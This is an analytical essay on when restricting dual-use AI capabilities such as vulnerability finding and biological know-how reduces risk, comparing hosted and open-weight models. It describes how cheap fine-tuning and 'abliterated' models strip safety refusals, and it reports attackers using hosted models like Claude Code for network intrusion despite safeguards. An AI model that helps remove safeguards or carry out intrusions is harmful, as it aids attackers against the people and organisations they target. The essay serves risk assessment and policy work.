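# Restricting Access to Dual-Use AI Capabilities: When It Reduces Risk and When It Entrenches Those Who Hold Them

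## What restricting a dual-use AI capability means, and why it is disputed

A dual-use AI capability is something an AI system can do that serves both harmful ends and protective or commercial ones. The usual example is finding software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an intruder in. A company's security staff need nearly the same help from a model to find and repair a flaw as a criminal needs to find and exploit it. Biology and chemistry raise the same problem. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, observes that the skills that make advanced models valuable to companies and universities also seem to make them dangerous.

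Some AI developers and governments now withhold such capabilities from most people to try to prevent attacks. Critics reply that this takes tools away from defenders and leaves a few companies and states with capabilities nobody else has. Following the dispute requires knowing what a developer withholds or releases, which is mostly a file of numbers.

### Weights, hosting and safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that turn a user's request into an answer. Training, which sets the weights, is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, while everyone else depends on someone who does for access.

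With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls. Users send requests over the internet, through an application such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets other software send them. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, compares a model to a helper. In his comparison, a company that hosts a model controls your dealings with the helper, while an open-weight model is a helper "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

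People often call these models "open source", but an open-source release would normally include the training code and data as well as the weights. Meta's Llama models, perhaps the best-known Western example, come without training code and under a restrictive licence. The distinction matters little for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run a model and to change it.

Changing a model usually means fine-tuning it, which is a short round of further training on a small set of examples that adjusts the weights for a particular task. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and a university might do it to improve the model's grasp of a minority language. Developers use similar methods to train models to refuse dangerous requests. As further safeguards, they run filters on their own servers to check requests and answers, and have staff look for abusive accounts. These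 further safeguards don't apply when someone downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere. The downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but more fine-tuning can remove them.

A model's safeguards are cheap to remove. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues (2024) undid a model's safety training with as few as ten hostile examples, for less than 20 US cents. Many people don't need to do this themselves, because others have already done it and reposted the modified models. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under the search term "abliterated", which refers to models whose refusals have been removed.

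However, the cheap attack in that experiment ran through OpenAI's own API. It targeted GPT-3.5 Turbo, a now-old hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, and the same method worked on the open-weight Llama 2. Gomes concludes that the weakness lies in fine-tuning and that restricting downloads addresses only one route to it. Gomes seems right about the weakness, but a host can inspect the examples a customer submits, close the account and stop serving the altered model, while the publisher of a downloaded model will probably never learn that anyone altered it.

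### The range of access

A developer can keep a model inside the laboratory, let anybody download it, or choose one of several arrangements in between. Those arrangements differ in how much the developer can still monitor, change or withdraw.

| Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff only | All use | The model and every safeguard | Everything, unless someone has stolen the weights |
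| Selected outside users, on the developer's servers | Requests, from users it has vetted | The model and every safeguard, for all users at once | Any user's access, or the whole model |
| The public, on the developer's servers | Requests, but often not who sends them or what they do with the answers | The same | The same |
| The public, with fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Requests, and the examples customers train on | The same, though customers' versions may have lost some refusals | The same, including customers' versions |
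| Anyone who downloads the weights | Nothing, for copies that others run | Later versions only, which users may ignore | Nothing, for copies already made |

The big step is the last one, letting people download the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after release: watch usage, cap the number of requests, spot anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The host loses these powers over any copy that someone downloads. Anthropic, which develops Claude, used some of them when it found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News notes that the discovery was possible partly because the company runs the model itself.

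Monitoring by a host also has limits, because a request to explain a piece of code looks the same whoever sends it, and the host doesn't see how the sender uses the answer.

Giving a selected group a model's weights is also very different from giving them access to a server, because the restriction lasts only as long as every recipient keeps the weights private. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its first LLaMA large language model. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3*.

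This is why people call the release of weights irreversible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes release as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model at any later date but can never close an open one. Bengio and colleagues add that sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which makes it harder for casual users to get, but a motivated person can still find a saved or rehosted copy. Release also makes dangerous flaws harder to fix, because a host can fix a closed model for everybody at once, while the publisher of an open-weight model can only offer a new version and hope people switch.

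The asymmetry gives a developer a reason to wait before releasing a model, but the strength of that reason depends on what people who could have used the model lose by waiting. Weights that a developer withholds might still be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable intruders. Proliferation, the spread of a capability to more actors, can also happen through deliberate release, imitation or independent development.

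### Three things that "restriction" can mean

Much of the public argument runs together measures that act on different things.

One way to restrict a capability is to withhold a model's weights. The public may still use the model, but the developer sets the terms and can monitor use. Developers often withhold weights for commercial reasons that have little to do with safety. Brookings, a think tank, acknowledges in an article favouring open weights that full control over deployment gives a company a strong incentive to invest in its model. A government can also require developers to restrict access to weights. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the congressional audit office GAO, it required exporters to obtain licences for the weights of the most advanced models as well as for advanced chips.

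A second measure limits who may use a hosted service. Developers sometimes do this voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it kept its Claude Mythos Preview from the public over cybersecurity concerns. Governments have also imposed such limits, and more abruptly. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so within days it switched both models off for every customer in the world, including Americans. This was possible only because the models were hosted. Soon afterwards OpenAI agreed to let the government approve each customer for its new GPT-5.6, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI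 fuels open-source surge*.

The third kind of restriction applies to whatever a rival would need to build a comparable model, mainly chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its chip controls to remote use. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they have reason to know that the centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The Associated Press, in *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), reports that the rule is meant to limit China's use of American chips to train its best models. The rule also ends the 2025 controls on model weights by formally rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, which the department had said in May 2025 it would not enforce (Legal 500, *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced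 Chips*, 2026).

Restrictions can also apply to knowledge, where the dispute is over distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities. A company can distil a hosted model without access to its weights by collecting enough of its answers. Controls on chips do not prevent this, and may make it more attractive, because distillation takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch.

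A person can consistently support one of these measures and oppose another. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. In the same statement, he called for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The measures also fail in different ways. Withholding one model's weights does not stop a rival from publishing its own, and chip controls do not remove a model that is already on the internet.

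### The case for restricting and the case against

People who favour restriction point out that many would-be attackers lack skill. A model that supplies the skill makes an attack possible for more people, and if they have the weights, they can remove the model's refusals and use it unmonitored. Once the weights are released, a mistake cannot be undone, and it is hard to be sure beforehand that a release is safe. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, telling the Canadian House of Commons that present tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

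The lack of a catastrophe so far does not reassure this camp. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against treating it as evidence of safety while capabilities are still rising quickly. This camp is also not reassured when each new model adds only a little to what attackers could already do. Bengio and colleagues call that addition the marginal risk of a release, and they point out that a series of small additions can add up to a large one.

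Amodei holds most of this view, and his company sells access to closed models, so it stands to lose customers to free ones of similar quality. That interest drew accusations in July 2026, when a strong Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, set off a dispute over whether Washington should restrict all open-weight models, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The factual half of the case also has support from Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that publishes open-weight models itself. They accept that developers lose sight of misuse and cannot reverse a release. But they add that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the danger at the frontier currently comes mainly from well-resourced attackers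 rather than lone amateurs.

Opponents of restriction argue that it won't stop those well-resourced attackers, because a state agency or an organised criminal group can use another model, steal one or build one. They say it reliably stops only people who obey it, many of whom are defenders. CBS News reports a case in which safeguards alone obstructed defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face's investigators turned to open-weight models because leading closed models had misclassified their reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it.

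Gomes also expects people who lose legitimate access and get no supervised alternative to move to informal channels and foreign providers, where fewer people can observe what they do. His evidence comes mostly from chip smuggling and from employees using AI tools their firms had prohibited, so it supports the general pattern better than it supports any claim about weapons. The last argument, about power, comes from Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of July 2026. Its signatories argue that if advanced AI is available only through a handful of closed models, one breach or breakdown can do wide damage, rivals find it harder to compete, and a few companies control technology that everyone else depends on.

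Those signatories also have interests. Nvidia would sell more chips if open-weight models were more widely used, as Shepard (2026) notes in Fortune. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* observes that Meta's free models undercut its rivals without hurting its advertising business. Google and OpenAI's reasons for signing are less clear, because they depend on selling closed models just as Anthropic does, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out. Even a company that gives its weights away can profit. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, still sells subscriptions and API access, a Brookings researcher told Scientific American in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Outside the industry, Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, sees open weights as one of the few ways for poorer countries to have their own AI capacity.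 *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, defends them as a tool for activists under authoritarian governments.

### What has to be estimated

The two camps agree on more than the tone of the dispute suggests. The companies behind the open letter concede that released weights pass out of the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. Amodei concedes that open weights widen access and strengthen competition. What remains in dispute is mostly a set of quantities, and they differ from one capability to the next, so an answer for software vulnerabilities may be wrong for pathogens. Someone deciding on a restriction has to estimate:

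1. **Who gains more, attackers or defenders, when both have the capability.** This depends on defensibility, meaning how far defenders can keep harm down in that situation. Amodei fears that biology will go badly here, because an attacker might work quickly while a defence takes years.
2. **Whom the restriction would delay.** A sophisticated attacker has the means to pursue substitutes, that is, other models or routes that are good enough. An opportunistic attacker would act only if the capability were easy and cheap to get. Defenders without special access belong in this count too.
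3. **How long it would hold.** The main measure is the lag between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one.
4. **What rival laboratories and governments will do.** If one of them releases an equivalent model anyway, one developer's restraint prevents much less harm.
5. **Whether a narrower measure would achieve most of the benefit.** A developer might publish weights that lack the dangerous capability, or give selected defenders the capability before the public.
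6. **How much power the restriction gives to those who keep access, and for how long.** A lasting gain of this kind, whether in markets, politics or military strength, is entrenchment.

Earlier restrictions, on AI and on other technologies, offer some check on these estimates before anyone weighs them against one another.

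## Judge whether attackers or defenders gain more from the capability

Defensibility comes before the other estimates because it determines how long a restriction has to last. If defenders can eventually use a capability to keep out attackers who also have it, the restriction only needs to last until those defences are in place. If no amount of work would keep the harm down, it has to last until someone invents a better defence, and nobody can say when that will be. Restricting a capability that is expected to leak within a year might still be worthwhile if defenders could use that year to prepare. If they couldn't, the restriction would reduce attacks for a year, after which the danger would be the same as before.

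Scholars of war have studied a version of this question for decades as the offence-defence balance. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance as the ratio of what an attacker must spend on forces to take territory to what the defender has spent. If it takes $3 million of forces to beat $1 million of defences, the ratio is three to one and the balance favours the defender.

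Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, applies the idea to AI models as an exchange rate, which is the harm that a unit of capability does in attackers' hands divided by the harm that the same unit prevents in defenders' hands. If the rate is above one, an equal gain in capability for both sides raises total harm. Commey takes the rate as an input, so reviewers of a release still have to estimate it, or at least judge whether it is above or below one. The rate may differ even within cybersecurity because, as Commey points out, a model can be able to find vulnerabilities but not to break into a network unaided.

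### What pushes the balance one way or the other

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full weights of GPT-2, an early text-writing model, because it worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Critics answered with arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually publish it after warning the software's maker. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether those arguments hold in other fields. They had in mind anything a laboratory might publish, from a bare result to a trained model, so their questions carry over to a decision about weights:

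1. Would attackers get the knowledge anyway, by working it out themselves or from other attackers? If so, publishing it adds little to the danger.
2. Could attackers use it? Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment and practice.
3. Would defenders have got it anyway, and could they use it?
4. Does an adequate fix exist, and would publication bring more people to work on one?
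5. How quickly and cheaply does the fix spread?

The questions about attackers identify people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to have discovered it alone. Publication makes the most difference to them. For model weights, the zone includes people who can run a model but could never have paid to train one.

Fields differ so much because some flaws are much easier to fix than others. A software company can often write a patch (a small correction to the program) within weeks and send it to users automatically. By contrast, when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, the only complete fix was to replace the locks, building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing a flaw is normal. Defenders are worse off still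 with nuclear weapons, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but does not help its neighbour build a better shelter.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will worsen security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security, mainly because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. When criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, they exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. This argument was good for GPT-2 but is weaker for a model that finds software flaws, because there the comparison with computer security fits almost exactly. It still holds for models that write convincing scam emails, which is one reason to be wary of a single verdict on all "cyber" capabilities.

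Shevlane and Dafoe also exclude the common argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what rule they would like the whole field to follow. That seems right for a professional body writing norms, but a single developer cannot set the rule for its rivals, so it needs to know what they will do.

### How the balance moves as both sides improve

Shevlane and Dafoe's questions describe the balance at one moment. A new AI model gives more ability to both sides at once, and that can move the balance even if nothing else changes. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, work this out for zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's makers and users don't yet know about. An attacker gets a zero-day by finding a flaw that no defender has found. If a system has N flaws, the attacker's effort is enough to find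 A of them and the defenders' effort is enough to find D, the attacker can expect to end up with

$$E[S] = \min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

zero-days. The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share of all flaws that the defenders have missed.

If a system has ten flaws and an attacker and a defender each find two at random, the attacker can expect 1.6 zero-days (flaws the defender has missed), because the two sides will mostly find different flaws. That number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten. Better search tools therefore help attackers first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where small armies leave gaps in a front line and large ones fill them.

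Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to make growing investment by both sides favour attackers at first and defenders later. A defender who fully covers a point must be able to defeat an attack there. Defenders must be able to cover every point if they invest enough. Attackers must be able to find gaps when investment is lower. And the attack as a whole must fail unless it succeeds at one or more points. If the second condition isn't met, the balance may never shift to defenders. They think this is true of missile attacks on a warship, because interceptors would get in each other's way long before they covered every point, so adding missiles on both sides keeps favouring the attacker.

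In their very simple zero-day model, Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws during the period, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort. They report that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions. The first assumption matters a good deal for AI, because defenders do better if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think highly optimised tools might do so. Two teams running the same AI model over the same program would presumably overlap more than two teams of people would, which would be a reason to want defenders to have the same model as attackers. However, attackers benefit when companies write new code, as they do all the time, because defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers add them.

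A more serious gap is that the formula treats a flaw as closed once a defender finds it, but the defender still has to fix it on every machine that matters before an attacker gets there. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave this out, but it is easy to add by replacing D with p times D, where p is the share of discovered flaws that defenders fix in time. When both sides find all ten flaws, the attacker now keeps 10 × (1 − p) of them, which is two if defenders fix 80% in time. If defenders fix half or fewer in time, the turn in their favour never comes, and every improvement in search tools leaves the attacker with more usable flaws until both sides find everything. Whether a flaw-finding model helps defenders therefore depends heavily on how fast people install patches, which has little to do with AI.

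### Software: a fast attack and a defence that slows down at the end

A defender has to find a flaw, confirm it, write a patch, check that the patch breaks nothing else, publish it, and get every user to install it. AI can speed up every step except the last, because the others are all work on code. Installation depends on who owns the machine. A company that runs a website can fix it immediately, and phones and laptops mostly update themselves. But to install a patch, a hospital may have to take a scanner out of service, and a factory may have to stop production. Meanwhile, attackers can use the published patch to locate the flaw.

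The attacker also starts by finding a flaw, then writes code to exploit it, gets into a network, moves from machine to machine and finally steals or breaks something. AI can speed up all of these steps, and the attacker doesn't have to wait for thousands of strangers to act. But the attacker has to avoid being noticed, because a defender who spots the intrusion at any stage can stop it.

Some of the most detailed public measurements of the attack chain come from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which has roughly 20 machines in four separate sections. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, from first looking around the network to taking it over completely, which the institute estimates would take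 a human expert about 20 hours. Each model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", represents a network that includes industrial equipment.

| Model | Full takeovers of "The Last Ones" | Full completions of "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (April) | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
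| GPT-5.5 (May) | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version (May) | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

The May figures come from the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With only ten attempts, the gap between one model and the next could partly be luck. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports an earlier result of two in ten for GPT-5.5. The partial scores are a little more informative. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. The institute also found that performance was still improving as models approached the token limit, so an attacker with a larger token budget would probably do better.

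An attacker can already afford to fail many times, because each attempt costs little. According to the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, a full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, got about as far as Opus 4.5 for an estimated $46. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, also open-weight, cost $1.19 but made less progress.

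Failing is riskier on a real network, though, than on the institute's test networks, which had no human defenders or defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute therefore claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody has got it inside, and says it cannot tell whether the model could take over a well-defended one. The results are strong evidence that AI gives intruders more than marginal help, but because nobody was defending, they can't show who would win if both sides had the model. The institute plans to add active defences to later tests, and those results would be much more direct evidence of which side gains more.

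There is less evidence on the defensive side, and some of it comes from the defenders themselves. Staff at the AI Security Institute spent two weeks using advanced models to search a test copy of their own research platform for configuration mistakes. They found and fixed several, including one in their cloud systems that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. This is encouraging, but it is close to the easiest case for defence, because an expert team was searching a system it owned and could fix the same day. A small business that depends on an outside supplier has to wait longer for a fix. On the attacking side, Bengio and colleagues note that AI companies' own security analyses describe criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in real operations.

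Any estimate of the cyber balance also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. The institute treats these figures with caution because its test set has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed nearly all of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came out after these measurements.

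This evidence suggests that attackers gain more now but defenders could gain more later, at least for software whose maker can update it centrally. Restricting flaw-finding models is therefore worthwhile mainly because it gives defenders time to patch, and only if they use that time. Old equipment that nobody updates stays exposed however long the restriction lasts, and so do people who can be tricked over the phone.

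### Biology: a defence that takes years

To cause harm with a pathogen, an attacker has to design or choose an agent, make it and release it. Defenders have to notice the outbreak, identify the cause, design a vaccine or drug, test it in people, manufacture it in enormous quantities and distribute it. AI may well shorten the design work for both, but design takes up very little of the defenders' time. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise the vaccine until that December, and most of the world's population waited much longer for a dose.

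Amodei's fear about biology rests on this difference in speed. In his July statement on Anthropic's website, he worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American government's programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, to show how slow even the best defence would be. For some diseases, a vaccine may never arrive. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which had no vaccine when they wrote. They add that publication looks better where researchers can develop an effective treatment within a reasonable time, so even within biology the answer varies from one pathogen to another.

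Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their four conditions are a useful check here. The doubtful condition is that defenders could eventually cover every point of attack. If each possible agent needs its own vaccine, they could not, and better tools on both sides would keep favouring the attacker. But some defences, such as masks, cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks, work against many agents and don't depend on knowing which one to expect. A country with enough of them might get fairly close to full coverage. Governments can build these defences without giving the public a model that helps design viruses, just as the centrifuge blueprint was no use for building shelters. The defences would make biology safer, but they aren't a strong reason to give the public access to the dangerous capability.

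Companies have struggled to determine how much present models help an attacker. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. Such tests mostly measure whether a model gives correct answers, and a person who has those answers may still fail in the laboratory.

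In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, they recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' safety classifiers. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, everyone worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

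Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), which was the study's main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference is far too small to be meaningful. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates in 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

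The trial had too little statistical power to prove that the biological danger is imaginary. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but far fewer did. They calculated that with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. In a later analysis that pooled the five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. So a very large effect is unlikely for these people and these models, but a moderate one is quite possible.

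The trial's other limits could make it overstate or understate the risk. Participants were given a laboratory and supplies, and some tasks were simpler than the real ones, so a lone novice outside the trial would have a much harder time. But the models dated from mid-2025, and participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Two in five members of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and people may have become better at using AI since then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

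The trial also tested only novices, who often can't tell when a model is wrong, and the models frequently suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials. Trained researchers can catch such mistakes, and Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason experts seem to get more from AI than their participants did. If so, the people in the Goldilocks zone for these models were those with some laboratory training, whom the trial left out by design. There are far fewer of them than novices, but they need much less help.

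The trial also measures only how much a model helps a novice attacker, not how quickly anyone could produce a vaccine. The two findings are compatible. Biology probably does favour attackers once a model gives them real practical help, but mid-2025 models apparently gave novices only modest help of that kind. Someone reviewing a 2026 model would need to repeat the measurement. If the help turns out to be large, a restriction has to last much longer than it would in software, because defenders can't simply release a patch during the delay.

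### What each side of the public argument would have to show

Amodei made his argument in a response to the open letter defending open-weight models, which 77 organisations had signed three days earlier, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. He objected to the letter's claim that broad access to capabilities helps defenders more than attackers, and said that the opposite was "at least as likely". Stated this generally, neither claim can be right or wrong, because neither names a capability. The claim about defenders is most plausible for software flaws, while Amodei's example comes from biology.

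To support the claim about software, the signatories would need figures on how often defenders install a fix before attackers exploit the flaw, in slow organisations as well as technology companies. Showing that AI helps defenders find many flaws isn't enough because, as the arithmetic of patching shows, they could find every flaw and still lose by installing fixes too late. The signatories would also need to compare downloadable weights with supervised access on a developer's servers. If defenders could do nearly all the same work on a hosted model, their gains would support wide access but only weakly support releasing the weights.

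Amodei's argument also has gaps. He needs evidence that a model raises the chance that someone will actually produce a dangerous agent, including the physical work, and the one trial described here gives him little support for novices with 2025 models. He also needs to show that the necessary materials are as easy to get as he says, and that countermeasures will stay slow. He offers a single programme as an example of slow countermeasures. His statement asserts most of this, and he says rigorous testing before release should settle it.

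Testing a model before release can show whether it finds software flaws or corrects a novice's mistakes, but not how long a hospital takes to install a patch or how fast a government can vaccinate a country. A regulator who relied on these tests alone would know a great deal about the attacker's half of Commey's exchange rate and almost nothing about the defender's half. Much of the data on defenders doesn't depend on any particular model, so software companies and health ministries could start collecting it now. For instance, they could record how long the slowest tenth of users take to install an urgent patch and how many months pass between approving a vaccine and getting it to most of the population.

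## Find out which attackers and defenders the restriction would delay

A restriction delays only the people who have no other way to get the capability. A hospital may wait a year for a model that finds software flaws, while a spy agency may already be using a similar one. Whoever decides on a restriction therefore has to work out who would be left without the capability, and for how long, before counting any delay as a benefit.

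### Marginal risk for each kind of actor

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that people should judge an open-weight model by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what existing alternatives allow. If a free model already gives good instructions for something harmful, a second model that gives equally good ones adds very little risk, even if its test scores look alarming on their own.

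OpenAI made a comparison of this kind in August 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Zhang reports that the company tested the model on the practical know-how and troubleshooting that laboratory biology requires. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. But open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot, which anyone could already download, did about as well. OpenAI still concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

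How much a reviewer thinks a model would help an attacker depends heavily on which attacker the reviewer has in mind. The same model may add nothing for a state weapons programme with its own scientists and a great deal for a graduate student who wants to do harm, so an average over the two would describe neither. Zhang complains that developers' reviews routinely leave the attacker implicit or inconsistently described, and proposes that they specify six things in advance: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and the time available. Anthropic came closer to this in February 2026, when it said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Because Anthropic named a type of actor, readers can ask what else such a programme could use.

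### Routes to a substitute

The easiest route is to wait for another developer to publish something similar. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, and American companies couldn't have prevented this by being cautious with their own models. Some published models are hard to run, though. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for running Kimi K3, whose weights it published in July 2026. A government laboratory can get access to that many, but small hospitals and most criminals can't.

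This route may be narrowing. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November 2026 that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models before release, and that Alibaba had launched its latest Qwen model without publishing the weights. China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks. These measures don't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

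A state or a large company can also train its own model. Chinese developers have built strong ones, and their government could presumably use such a model before the public does. Few criminal groups could afford to train one. The hacking groups described below appear to have relied on models that others trained and put their own effort into the software around them.

Theft would save an attacker the cost of training. By the end of 2025, the closest thing to a publicly confirmed theft was the LLaMA leak, but people are certainly trying. CrowdStrike (2026), an American security company, said in June that China-linked groups were increasing their spying on technology firms to steal AI capabilities they couldn't build fast enough. This is evidence of intent and opportunity, but weaker evidence that anyone has stolen a model. CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest in this threat because it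 sells protection against it.

Distilling a hosted model requires access only to its answers, so no break-in is needed. According to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP*, a White House memo of April 2026 accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The accusation comes from a government with an interest in the matter, but the technique is known to work. DeepSeek published six smaller distilled models alongside R1.

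Someone who copies a model by training on its answers can learn only from the answers it gives. If a hosted model reliably refuses to write attack code, the copier gets few examples of it, but can still copy general programming skill, which may be most of what an attacker needs. A model can still be copied this way if its developer withholds the weights but sells public access. Limiting access to a few vetted customers prevents most of this copying.

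An attacker can also pay somebody else to deal with the restriction. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes a Chinese start-up of about ten people that sold hacking software for the equivalent of $44,500 to $74,000. The security firm CyCraft found that, during an attack on a Western think tank, the start-up had used ChatGPT to help build a component for reading stolen messages. At least four hacking groups bought its products. They bought software rather than access to ChatGPT, but they got some of the benefit of a hosted model without needing an account.

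Others get a hosted model to help them despite its safeguards. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, told Bloomberg that a group it calls Slime22 had used Anthropic's Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems. Lawfare, an American publication on security and law, describes an earlier group that built an attack framework and let Claude do the hacking. The hacking was error-prone and noisy, but it sometimes worked. Withholding the weights did not keep the capability from these attackers, but it left Anthropic able to detect them and close their accounts.

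A state agency can try all of these routes at once. A law-abiding defender can't steal weights or buy from a hacking start-up, and an opportunistic attacker won't make the effort. Both mostly depend on somebody publishing a model that is cheap to run, so a restriction delays both until that happens.

### What a release would add for each actor

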